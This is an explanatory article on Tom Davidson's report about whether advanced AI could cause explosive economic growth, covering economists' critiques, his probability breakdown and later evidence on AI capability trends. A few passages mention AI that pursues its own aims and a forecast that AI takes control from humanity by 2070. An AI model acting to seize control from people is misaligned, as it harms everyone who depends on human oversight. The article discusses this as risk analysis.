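| Three-quarters | 4 times | 8 times |
| Half | 9 times | 27 times |
| A quarter | 36 times | 216 times |
| A tenth | 225 times | 3,375 times |

When σ is 0.5, machines have to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks before a tenfold speedup is possible, no matter how intelligent the machines are. When σ is 0.67, about 30 percent is enough. Jones concludes that the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

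The table assumes that telescopes, particle accelerators and laboratory equipment become infinitely productive too. If AI improves only half of the work that machines now do and takes over none of the human tasks, the largest possible speedup for a σ of 0.5 falls from 2.25 to 1.44. With the same formula and σ, if AI could do everything except experiments, and experiments now made up a third of research spending, progress could become at most nine times as fast.

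Jones bases his choice of σ partly on a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a value equivalent to about 0.5 in the typical field. But they estimated it from differences among the people in research teams, so it may not apply to machines that replace people. Jones also argues, more informally, that economists do not understand the economy vastly better than before, even though a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand.

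A tenfold speedup in one field would not make the whole economy grow ten times as fast, because of what Jones calls a "double bottleneck": slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow fields hold back the economy. He also expects the initial gain to be larger than the lasting one, because research gets harder as technology advances. But the model holds the research budget fixed, so it leaves out the feedback loop central to Davidson's argument, in which higher output pays for more research. The model is therefore better at showing how much AI could accelerate research at first than at ruling out explosive growth later.

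Jones considers speedups of 1.2 or 1.5 times much more feasible and argues that they would still matter enormously. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, the standard of living after 150 years would be almost 50 times as high as today, instead of about 15 times.

Jones still has doubts about full automation. In the essay for AI Frontiers, he calls it "still far off", because machines would have to excel at all cognitive and physical work, and people would have to want robots to serve them in almost everything. In KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, a 2026 podcast episode, he says nothing in history suggests machines could suddenly replace all labor. But if they did, he adds, output would be enormous, and the remaining problem would be how to distribute it.

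## What the other reviewers disputed

Dietrich Vollrath, a growth economist at the University of Houston, was even more skeptical than Jones. Davidson asked him how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace people in every task. Vollrath put the chance at about zero for GWP, but at perhaps 20 percent for productivity, or output per unit of labor and capital.

The archived copy of Davidson's report also lists reviews by Paul Gaggl, an economist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, and by Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel. Vollrath and Gaggl, like Jones, reviewed the final version, and Davidson answered them mostly in correspondence. Korinek reviewed an earlier draft in *Comments on GWP Growth*, and Davidson changed the text in response.

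### Working less as productivity rises

Vollrath argued that models of research explain productivity, whereas Davidson's forecast is about output. The two grow together only if people keep supplying as much labor and capital as before. People in rich countries already work far fewer hours than their grandparents did. If productivity grew by 30 percent a year and only a third of that reached wages, wages would double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn nearly four times as much at 35, even without a promotion, and could retire. Others might work 15 hours a week, as John Maynard Keynes speculated, or take every second year off.

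In Vollrath's example, productivity rises by 30 percent, people supply 30 percent less labor and capital, and output does not grow, though a reduction of 23 percent would be enough to prevent growth. But people could not keep this up for long. Ten years of such reductions would shrink a 40-hour week to less than three hours. In the past, incomes kept rising, which means people took only part of their gains as free time.

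Davidson replied that people could work less without reducing output if robots took their place. Vollrath agreed that this would probably be true eventually, but said that even then people might choose to own less capital, because a family can use only so many robot servants.

### Running out of things to want

Vollrath bases his argument about demand on the Baumol effect. The faster some products improve, the sooner people spend most of their money on the others, and the sooner total growth slows. For growth to be explosive, AI would therefore have to improve nearly everything.

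Vollrath doubted that AI could drive explosive growth. AI might invent a lighter material for airplanes, but he did not see how it could improve a massage or an exercise class. He also thought people would not want some improvements. He does not want dinner with his wife at a nice restaurant to be faster or more efficient, for example, and he speculated that businesses would increasingly sell handmade goods because making them is inefficient. He acknowledged that entirely new kinds of products could keep growth high for a while.

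His book *Fully Grown* (2020) attributes the slowdown in American growth mainly to smaller families, an aging population and a shift toward services, and treats these as results of prosperity. The book is about an economy that depends on human workers, so it supports his view of demand more than his forecast for an automated economy.

Davidson replied, as he had to Jones, that poor countries could catch up and that everyone could live like the rich. Vollrath accepted the first point because billions of people still lack goods that people in rich countries take for granted, so demand might not limit growth for another hundred years. He rejected the second, noting that Jeff Bezos has about 60,000 times Vollrath's wealth but does not own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Bezos reinvests most of his income, and what he does buy probably takes a lot of labor, such as a suit made from hand-spun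 yarn.

To explain the difference between consumption and productivity, Vollrath imagined 99 people who each consume one unit of goods, made with one unit of inputs, and one rich person who consumes 10,000 units, each made with two units of inputs. If everyone consumed what the rich person does, output would rise 99-fold, but productivity would fall slightly, from 0.502 to 0.5.

The example shows that people can live like Bezos without their economy becoming more productive. But it is not evidence against explosive growth, because Davidson defined that by output. The economy in the example needs about 100 times its original inputs, which robots could supply in Davidson's scenario. Robots could not, however, supply goods that people value for being made by a person.

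Vollrath was sure that productivity would eventually reach a maximum but did not know whether this would be 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 times today's level. Gaggl took the growth in Bill Gates's wealth between 2017 and 2018, about $4 billion, as a rough upper limit on what one person could consume in a year. Average output per person was about $23,000, so it would have to rise about 174,000-fold to reach that limit.

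| Level at which people want no more, compared with today | Years to reach it at 30% growth | Years to reach it at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 | 35 |
| 10 times | 9 | 116 |
| 100 times | 18 | 233 |
| 1,000 times | 26 | 349 |
| 174,000 times (Gaggl's limit) | 46 | 609 |

Population size matters little. Even with 100 billion people on Earth, everyone would reach Gaggl's limit after about 56 years of 30 percent growth in total output.

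Gaggl's limit is probably far too high, because an increase in wealth is not the same as spending. But even a limit of 100 times today's level would allow 18 years of explosive growth. Vollrath was open to a limit of 100 or 1,000 times today's level. That is hard to reconcile with a probability of about zero for explosive growth, unless demand slows growth long before the limit is reached. He expected demand to slow growth, but called the strength of this effect an open question.

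Gaggl drew a different conclusion from the idea of a limit. He doubted that growth could keep accelerating over the very long run, but he found a few decades of explosive growth conceivable. Davidson replied that better technology could keep raising consumption without using more resources. Gaggl agreed, but suggested that people who had enough of everything might want variety instead. Innovation and happiness could then increase while GWP stayed the same.

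Vollrath conceded more when Davidson asked about wants that have no obvious limit. Countries competing for power might spend more on weapons as weapons became cheaper. Davidson also described robots that mine materials, build more robots and do medical research. Vollrath could imagine people letting such robots multiply indefinitely, because "I always want more health, but I won't always want more butlers." This is a large concession from someone who put the chance of explosive growth at about zero, because it means that demand could keep an automated economy growing after everyone has enough household goods.

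Gaggl's calculation assumes that people own all the output and decide what to do with it. He asked why people would remain in charge if AI produced the ideas, and whether an AI with its own aims would pursue growth at all. Growiec has since written about this in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a working paper on existential risk and growth listed on his EconPapers page.

Gaggl and Korinek had both studied how governments could steer innovation toward tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Gaggl also suggested that if full automation could make everyone extremely rich within a few decades, governments might do better to allow it and redistribute income during the transition. Davidson thought steering could still be a good idea on balance.

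### Whose output counts

Korinek questioned whether GWP is the right thing to forecast. GWP counts what people consume and the capital goods that help produce it. For an AI system running on a server, electricity and maintenance are closer to food and medicine, but national accounts treat them as intermediate goods and don't add them to GDP separately. If AI systems drove up the price of energy, inflation-adjusted human GDP could even fall.

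One of Korinek's central scenarios was an AI takeoff during which human GDP stays relatively flat. He imagined two islands that trade with each other, one inhabited by people and the other by AIs whose technology doubles every year. The people sell oil to the AIs and buy amazing services in return, but these services make up only a small part of what people consume, and energy gets more expensive every year. Human GDP therefore grows modestly while the AIs' GDP almost doubles each year, and this could continue indefinitely.

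Davidson adopted the distinction and credited it to Korinek's review in the correspondence published with Jones's *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* But the published report still defines explosive growth by GWP.

Korinek's scenario weakens the inference that led Davidson to study growth. Good evidence that GWP will grow slowly would rule out transformative AI as Cotra defined it, but not AI that transforms the world without appearing in human GDP. How far the two economies could diverge depends partly on who owns the machines. Korinek notes that the accounts already include new server farms as investment. If companies doubled their spending on such equipment every year, GWP would eventually grow very fast too. Human GDP could stay flat only if most of the AI economy's expansion happened outside the accounts, as it does on the second island.

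### Reasoning from past growth

Vollrath thought the report treated explosive growth as the expected outcome and then examined reasons to doubt it. He would have started from growth of 1 to 4 percent and required an argument for anything faster. As an analogy, he noted that his daughter tripled in weight in a year as a baby, and would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18 if she had kept growing at that rate. The biological theory of why children stop growing involves many precise hormone levels, but he argued that it predicts weight much better than extrapolation does.

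Korinek made a similar comparison with the size of living things. Organisms were single-celled for billions of years, then became larger, and eventually dinosaurs appeared. Someone extrapolating this trend might have expected animals tall enough to reach the moon.

These comparisons are good warnings against relying on a curve without a theory to explain it. But biologists can observe many children and species, while economists have only one world economy and have not seen how its growth ends. The same caution applies to extrapolating 2 percent growth. Vollrath agreed with Davidson that the past cannot rule out explosive growth.

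Davidson replied that he had meant to contrast two trends, not to make acceleration the default, and said he had edited the abstract. The published abstract mentions steady frontier growth and the long acceleration in the same sentence.

Korinek would put some weight on each trend continuing and significant weight on neither continuing. Several unrelated processes might have produced what looks like a single pattern. Davidson agreed and revised the report to say that all existing growth models may leave out something important. Korinek attributed the industrial revolution to a fundamental break in how the economy worked, which resembles Garfinkel's view that growth rose in a single step.

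If growth accelerates only after AI can replace workers, past growth cannot predict when such AI will arrive. Korinek said such a forecast would require evidence that technology had gradually become a better substitute for labor over the past two centuries, and he saw no clear sign of this. Growth models could still show what to watch for, namely increasing returns to the inputs an economy can accumulate.

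### Which growth models to trust

This last point led to the clearest change in the report. The draft focused on whether the supply of labor responds to output. Korinek suggested asking more generally which inputs matter for production, which of them people can accumulate, and whether those have decreasing, constant or increasing returns. Whether AI counts as labor or capital matters less under this framing. Davidson adopted it, and in the report's abstract now attributes both past and possible future acceleration to increasing returns to accumulable inputs.

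Vollrath thought the best argument for explosive growth was that AI could do research. If the number of AI researchers grew by 20 percent a year, instead of the 2 percent he assumed for human researchers, productivity should eventually grow about ten times as fast, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. The semi-endogenous formula from the first section supports that ratio, but with φ at −2.1, productivity growth would rise only from about 0.65 percent to 6.5 percent a year. Research effort would have to grow much faster than 20 percent a year to produce explosive growth this way.

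Gaggl also considered semi-endogenous models the most plausible explanation of past growth. He compared research to fishing for ideas in a pond that holds a large but finite number of them. People catch fewer as the pond empties, but sufficiently intelligent AI might keep catching them at a high, constant rate, even if people still had to build the resulting products. He was confident that this could raise growth above 2 percent. He asked "why not?" about growth above 30 percent, siding with Davidson's ignorance story.

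Vollrath and Korinek questioned how much weight to put on knife-edge conditions. Vollrath said economists no longer base their work on the early models that need a parameter to have one exact value. He did not think semi-endogenous models have the same problem, because research depends on the number of people whether or not that number grows exponentially. But he agreed with Davidson that slower population growth should lower productivity growth. Korinek argued that every theory with predictive power, including Newtonian physics, imposes strict conditions, and that those conditions should be judged by whether they are plausible and fit the evidence. He found the report reasonably balanced on this.

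Davidson's report credits Growiec with a proof about knife-edge conditions and Trammell with noticing the flaw in how the task-based model treats new tasks. It does not report an overall verdict on explosive growth from either of them.

In his own research, Growiec models production as a combination of hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which provides the instructions. Human muscles and machines are both hardware, while human thinking and computer code are both software. People and machines can replace each other within either category, but hardware and software cannot replace each other. A crane, for example, needs instructions to lift anything. *Automation, Partial and Full*, which RePEc's *Jakub Growiec* page lists as a 2020 working paper and a 2022 journal article, uses this model to examine how automation affects workers. If machines do only part of a complex task,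 human work on the rest becomes more valuable and limits growth. If they do the whole task, human work no longer limits growth, and demand for it falls. The model is therefore consistent with Davidson's view that complete automation differs from further partial automation, but it does not estimate how soon complete automation will happen.

Trammell's post *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* notes that nearly all work on how AI affects growth has used semi-endogenous models, including Davidson's report and Trammell's own survey with Korinek. The agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

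### Where the economists agreed

Jones, Vollrath, Gaggl and Korinek all accepted that growth can accelerate in theory if machines replace people widely enough, and none of them treated a century of steady growth as a reason to dismiss the question. They also doubted that very fast growth could last forever. Korinek thought the possibility of super-exponential growth over periods that matter to people deserved serious attention, though he warned that it might not show up in human GDP. Gaggl found Davidson's assessment "quite reasonable" and saw a positive probability of explosive growth for at least some time, but Jones and Vollrath were much more doubtful.

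Jones and Vollrath both relied on the Baumol effect, but they emphasized different bottlenecks. Jones focused on tasks that machines cannot do or that more machines would not improve, while Vollrath focused on products that people would not want more of or would not want machines to make. Better robots and faster invention could overcome many of Jones's bottlenecks but would do little about Vollrath's unless they also led to new things that people wanted.

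## How the report arrived at about 30 percent

Davidson's probability of roughly 30 percent comes from an appendix in which he splits the question into smaller ones, answers each with a probability and multiplies the answers. Davidson calls the result "a pragmatic guide to forming probabilities" and warns that it involves vague concepts and difficult judgment calls. The main calculation has three steps:

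1. The chance that a virtual worker exists by 2080 is about 45 percent.
2. If it does, the chance that AI of this kind tends to cause explosive growth is 80 percent.
3. If it has that tendency, the chance that no outside limit stops it is 75 percent.

Multiplying 80 percent by 75 percent gives a 60 percent chance of explosive growth once the AI exists. Multiplying that by 45 percent gives 27 percent. Davidson also allows a 2 percent chance that growth explodes without such AI. This applies only to the 55 percent of cases in which the AI does not arrive in time, so it adds about one percentage point. The total is 28 percent, which he rounds to 30.

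### What the 30 percent measures

In most of the report, explosive growth means total GWP growing by more than 30 percent a year, with no minimum duration. In the appendix, it means output per person growing by more than 30 percent a year for more than ten years, beginning before 2100. Measuring per person makes little difference, because world population now grows by less than 1 percent a year. The duration matters more, because ten years at 30 percent would multiply output per person by almost 14. A ceiling below that level would rule out explosive growth under the appendix's definition, even if it allowed a shorter boom.

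The appendix gives probabilities for four outcomes. The last column of the table shows what Davidson's inputs imply before he rounds the results.

| Growth of output per person until 2100 | Davidson's figure | Before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive: above 30% a year for more than 10 years | 30% | 28% |
| Faster: above 5% a year for more than 20 years, but not explosive | 8% | 7% |
| Steady: an average of 1.5–5% a year | 25% | 25% |
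| Slowing: an average below 1.5% a year | 40% | 40% |

These categories do not account for short booms. If output per person grew by 30 percent a year for five years and by 2 percent a year for the other 75, the average would be about 3.6 percent, and Davidson would count this as steady growth. The chance that growth passes 30 percent at some point this century must therefore be somewhat higher than his figure for explosive growth. The calculation also implicitly assumes that civilization does not collapse.

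### The chance of a virtual worker by 2080

Davidson chose 2080 because he allowed up to 20 years for growth to speed up after the AI arrived. To estimate the chance that it would arrive by then, he took a weighted average of three forecasts.

| Forecast | Chance by 2080 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, after Davidson's adjustment | 50% | 0.70 | 35 points |
| AI researchers' | 45% | 0.15 | 6.75 points |
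| Davidson's own, from historical comparisons | 15% | 0.15 | 2.25 points |
| Weighted average | | 1 | 44% |

Cotra's forecast depends on when people will be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. Her best guess was about a 70 percent chance by 2080, with a low estimate of 40 percent and a high estimate of 90. Davidson used 50 percent. He explains in his notes that he gave less weight than Cotra did to "short horizon" paths, on which AI can acquire the necessary abilities by training on brief tasks. He also suspected that explosive growth would require robots with human-level abilities. If he had used Cotra's best guess, his estimates would have been 58 percent for a virtual worker and 36 percent for explosive growth.

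The figure for AI researchers comes from a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the answers implied a chance of about 60 percent by 2080. They asked others when people could build such machines for every occupation, and those answers implied about 25 percent by 2075. Davidson extended the second figure to 30 percent by 2080, then averaged the two results. The questions describe almost the same achievement, so the gap suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers.

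For the remaining forecast, Davidson used his own earlier report, which compares the development of human-level AI with other technological developments. His best guess there was a 15 percent chance of human-level AI by 2080, within a range of 4 to 30 percent.

None of the three forecasts is exactly about a virtual worker. Grace and colleagues asked about physical as well as mental work, Davidson's earlier report covers only cognitive tasks, and Cotra defined her target by its effect on the world. Their average, 44 percent, is a reasonable but rough guess.

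### The chance that such AI tends to cause explosive growth

For this step, Davidson imagines the AI robots from his main argument. He reached 80 percent as follows:

1. He put about 80 percent of his weight on idea-based models, which predict explosive growth from AI robots if their parameters are realistic.
2. He raised this to 90 percent because several other kinds of model make the same prediction. One is Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, in which workers become more productive by learning on the job.
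3. He lowered it to 80 percent again because the models may be unreliable for an economy in which capital can entirely replace human labor.

Davidson prefers idea-based models partly because productivity has contributed more to past growth than machines or skills have. Models in which growth comes from accumulating capital or skills also explain steady growth only under knife-edge conditions. He gives their predictions about AI less weight because they might be accidental results of the equations. It is easy to see why AI as capable as a person would speed up research, but less clear why it would strengthen the effect of accumulating machines. Some of these models, including Frankel's, don't predict explosive growth, although Davidson thinks they have other serious problems.

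The cut from 90 to 80 percent means that Davidson sees only about a one-in-nine chance that models predicting explosive growth would fail in an automated economy. That is a small allowance for error about an economy nobody has observed, and the agreement among the models does little to justify it because they share their main assumptions. With a one-in-three chance of failure, the 80 percent would become 60, and the chance of explosive growth would fall from 28 to 21 percent.

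### The chance that an outside limit prevents it

Davidson gives a 25 percent chance that obstacles the growth models leave out would prevent explosive growth. He calls them "unanticipated bottlenecks", although he names several in the main text.

Davidson lists seven obstacles that could prevent explosive growth, the last of which is everything he has not thought of. If the seven were independent and equally likely to prevent it, each would need a probability of only 4 percent to produce a combined 25 percent. At 10 percent each, the combined figure would be 52 percent. The obstacles are probably not independent, because AI that could get around one might also get around others, so 25 percent is not unreasonable. But Davidson did very little research on this number, and in the main text he says only that it is below 50 percent.

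He also doubts the 60 percent he gets by combining this step with the previous one. If he had directly estimated the chance of explosive growth given AI robots, he would have said about 75 percent, which would have raised the overall probability to 35 percent.

### How Davidson estimated the other outcomes

If an outside limit takes effect, growth could still rise a lot first. Davidson gives an 80 percent chance that it passes 5 percent before then, since large countries have grown much faster than that. This produces the 7 percent for faster but not explosive growth. He calls the 80 percent figure somewhat arbitrary, because the same limit might already be slowing the richest countries. In the remaining 20 percent of these cases, growth stays below 5 percent, and counting them as steady growth reproduces his 25 percent for that outcome.

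If a virtual worker arrives but has no tendency to cause explosive growth, Davidson considers steady and slowing growth equally likely. If it doesn't arrive and nothing else causes explosive growth, he gives slowing growth a 65 percent chance. He starts from his 75 percent weight on semi-endogenous models, which predict a slowdown as population growth falls, and subtracts 10 points because less capable AI might still raise growth.

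The 2 percent chance of an explosion without a virtual worker covers causes that nobody has imagined, as well as technologies such as computer emulations of human brains. Davidson says that 5 to 10 percent could also be reasonable, but even 10 percent would raise the overall probability by only about four points. Nearly all of the 30 percent therefore comes from his theory of what AI would do. The ignorance story contributes very little directly, although it is one of his three main arguments for taking explosive growth seriously.

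### How the objections changed the numbers

Davidson judged each objection in words, and only some of these judgments affect the calculation.

| Objection | Davidson's verdict | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Research is getting harder | Unconvincing in the main text, partly convincing in the appendix | None of its own, since the growth models include it |
| 30% growth is far outside the observed range | Unconvincing | None |
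| Some models imply infinite output | Unconvincing | None |
| Nobody has confirmed the growth models | Partly convincing | Similar doubts lower 90% to 80% |
| No sector shows signs of an explosion | Partly convincing | None, since it mainly concerns the years before 2040 |
| A few tasks may resist automation | Partly convincing | None of its own |
| Other limits may slow a human economy | Partly convincing | The 25% chance of an outside limit |

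The conclusions about research getting harder contradict each other less than they seem to, because Davidson's main text considers machines that do all kinds of work, while the appendix also considers machines that do only research.

A more serious problem is that the calculation has no clear place for tasks that resist automation. The 80 percent assumes that no such tasks remain, because AI robots can by definition do every job. The forecasts for a virtual worker cover what AI will be able to do on a computer and leave out whether the rest of the economy could keep up. Davidson might have included these tasks in the 25 percent for outside limits, but they are not on his list. They were Benjamin Jones's main reason for doubt. Someone who gave them a separate 30 percent chance of preventing explosive growth would lower the overall probability from 28 to 20 percent.

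Davidson did not use the 2018 survey of growth economists in the calculation either, although he considered it the most compelling evidence for the standard story. The only survey he included asked AI researchers when machines could replace people, not how this would affect growth. He also left out the forecasts from Roodman's model and the growth multiplier model. The long history of accelerating growth affects the result only because it increased his confidence in idea-based models.

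### Why other figures are in circulation

In the main text, Davidson gives explosive growth a probability of more than 10 percent. He multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one-third that explosive growth follows. These are lower bounds, so they are compatible with his best guesses of 45 and 60 percent in the appendix. His post for general readers also uses the lower bound of "at least 10%". Similarly, the post gives at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only about every 50 years, while the appendix gives slowing growth a 40 percent chance.

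In the introduction to their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu mistakenly describe Davidson's 30 percent as conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced AI. The 30 percent already includes the chance that such AI never arrives. Davidson's conditional figure is 60 percent. If it were 30, his overall probability would be only about 15 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu's own overall estimate is higher than Davidson's. They give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100, which, like his 30 percent, allows for the chance that the AI never arrives.

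Davidson wrote that on a different day he might have said 15 percent or 60 percent instead of 30. With the same forecast for AI, he would have had to lower the conditional probability from 60 to about 31 percent to get 15 percent. Reaching 60 percent with the original conditional probability would have required certainty that a virtual worker would arrive by 2080. He was confident only that explosive, steady and slowing growth each deserved a probability above 10 percent.

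### What AI progress since 2021 changes

The clearest new evidence concerns the chance of a virtual worker by 2080. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon". A system with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Most tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), and it has since added longer ones.

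*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, reports that with the longer tasks included, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that this pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but still gives a median forecast of about three years until artificial general intelligence.

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. If time horizons kept growing tenfold a year, they would rise from eight hours to 2,000 in about 2.4 years. At a tenth of that pace, it would take about 24 years, still long before 2080. We can't use this calculation to date the arrival of a virtual worker, because succeeding half the time is not good enough for most jobs, and many jobs don't have answers that are easy to check. But these problems cast much more doubt on a forecast for 2028 than on one for 2080. Davidson's 45 percent now looks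 far too low, and a figure above 90 percent is easier to defend.

Davidson had already become more confident about this step by 2023. In the 80,000 Hours interview *How quickly AI could transform the world*, he said that AI capable of taking control from humanity was more likely to exist by 2070 than he had thought a year earlier, and was "pretty likely" within 20 years. His estimate of the chance that AI would actually take control by 2070 had risen from a little over 10 percent to about 20 percent.

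Davidson also suggested that within 10 to 15 years, AI might make its developers about five times as productive, and that soon afterwards it could do all the work they do on computers. The computers used to train such a system might then run 100 million copies of it. He considered it conservative to expect AI capabilities to improve a thousandfold within a year unless people deliberately slowed development.

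These estimates concern AI's abilities and who controls it, so they do not directly replace the 30 percent figure for explosive growth. Neither does the simulation he published with three economists in 2026, which shows what would follow from certain assumptions about automation but does not estimate how likely those assumptions are.

### Recalculating the probability

The table shows how the overall probability changes with each step of the calculation. It keeps Davidson's 2 percent for explosive growth without a virtual worker.

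| Chance of a virtual worker by 2080 | Chance that it tends to cause explosive growth | Result if outside limits have a 25% chance of preventing it | Result if they have a 50% chance | Result if they have a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 80% | 28% | 19% | 10% |
| 70% | 80% | 43% | 29% | 15% |
| 95% | 80% | 57% | 38% | 19% |
| 45% | 50% | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| 95% | 50% | 36% | 24% | 12% |

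Raising the chance of a virtual worker to 95 percent, with the other assumptions unchanged, doubles the probability of explosive growth to 57 percent. It also cuts the probability of slowing growth from 40 to 13 percent, because most of that 40 percent came from futures in which the AI did not arrive in time. But if outside limits have a 75 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, its probability falls to 19 percent, below Davidson's original estimate, even though the AI is almost certain to arrive.

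The date when the AI arrives also affects the later steps. A 40-year delay caused by permits, mines and factories would prevent explosive growth this century if the AI arrived in 2080, but not if it arrived in 2035. Someone who expects AI early should therefore give less weight to limits that only cause delay. Permanent limits, such as a lasting preference for services provided by people, would matter just as much whenever the AI arrived.

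Once a virtual worker is nearly certain, the probability of explosive growth depends almost entirely on what happens to the economy afterwards. Davidson's estimates of that come from models nobody has tested in an automated economy and from a guess about outside limits. Skeptics also have to make a stronger assumption than they did in 2021. Back then, someone could accept Davidson's AI forecast and put explosive growth at 10 percent by assuming that a virtual worker would have about a 20 percent chance of causing it. If the AI is 95 percent likely to arrive, they have to assume a chance of only about 10 percent to get the same result.
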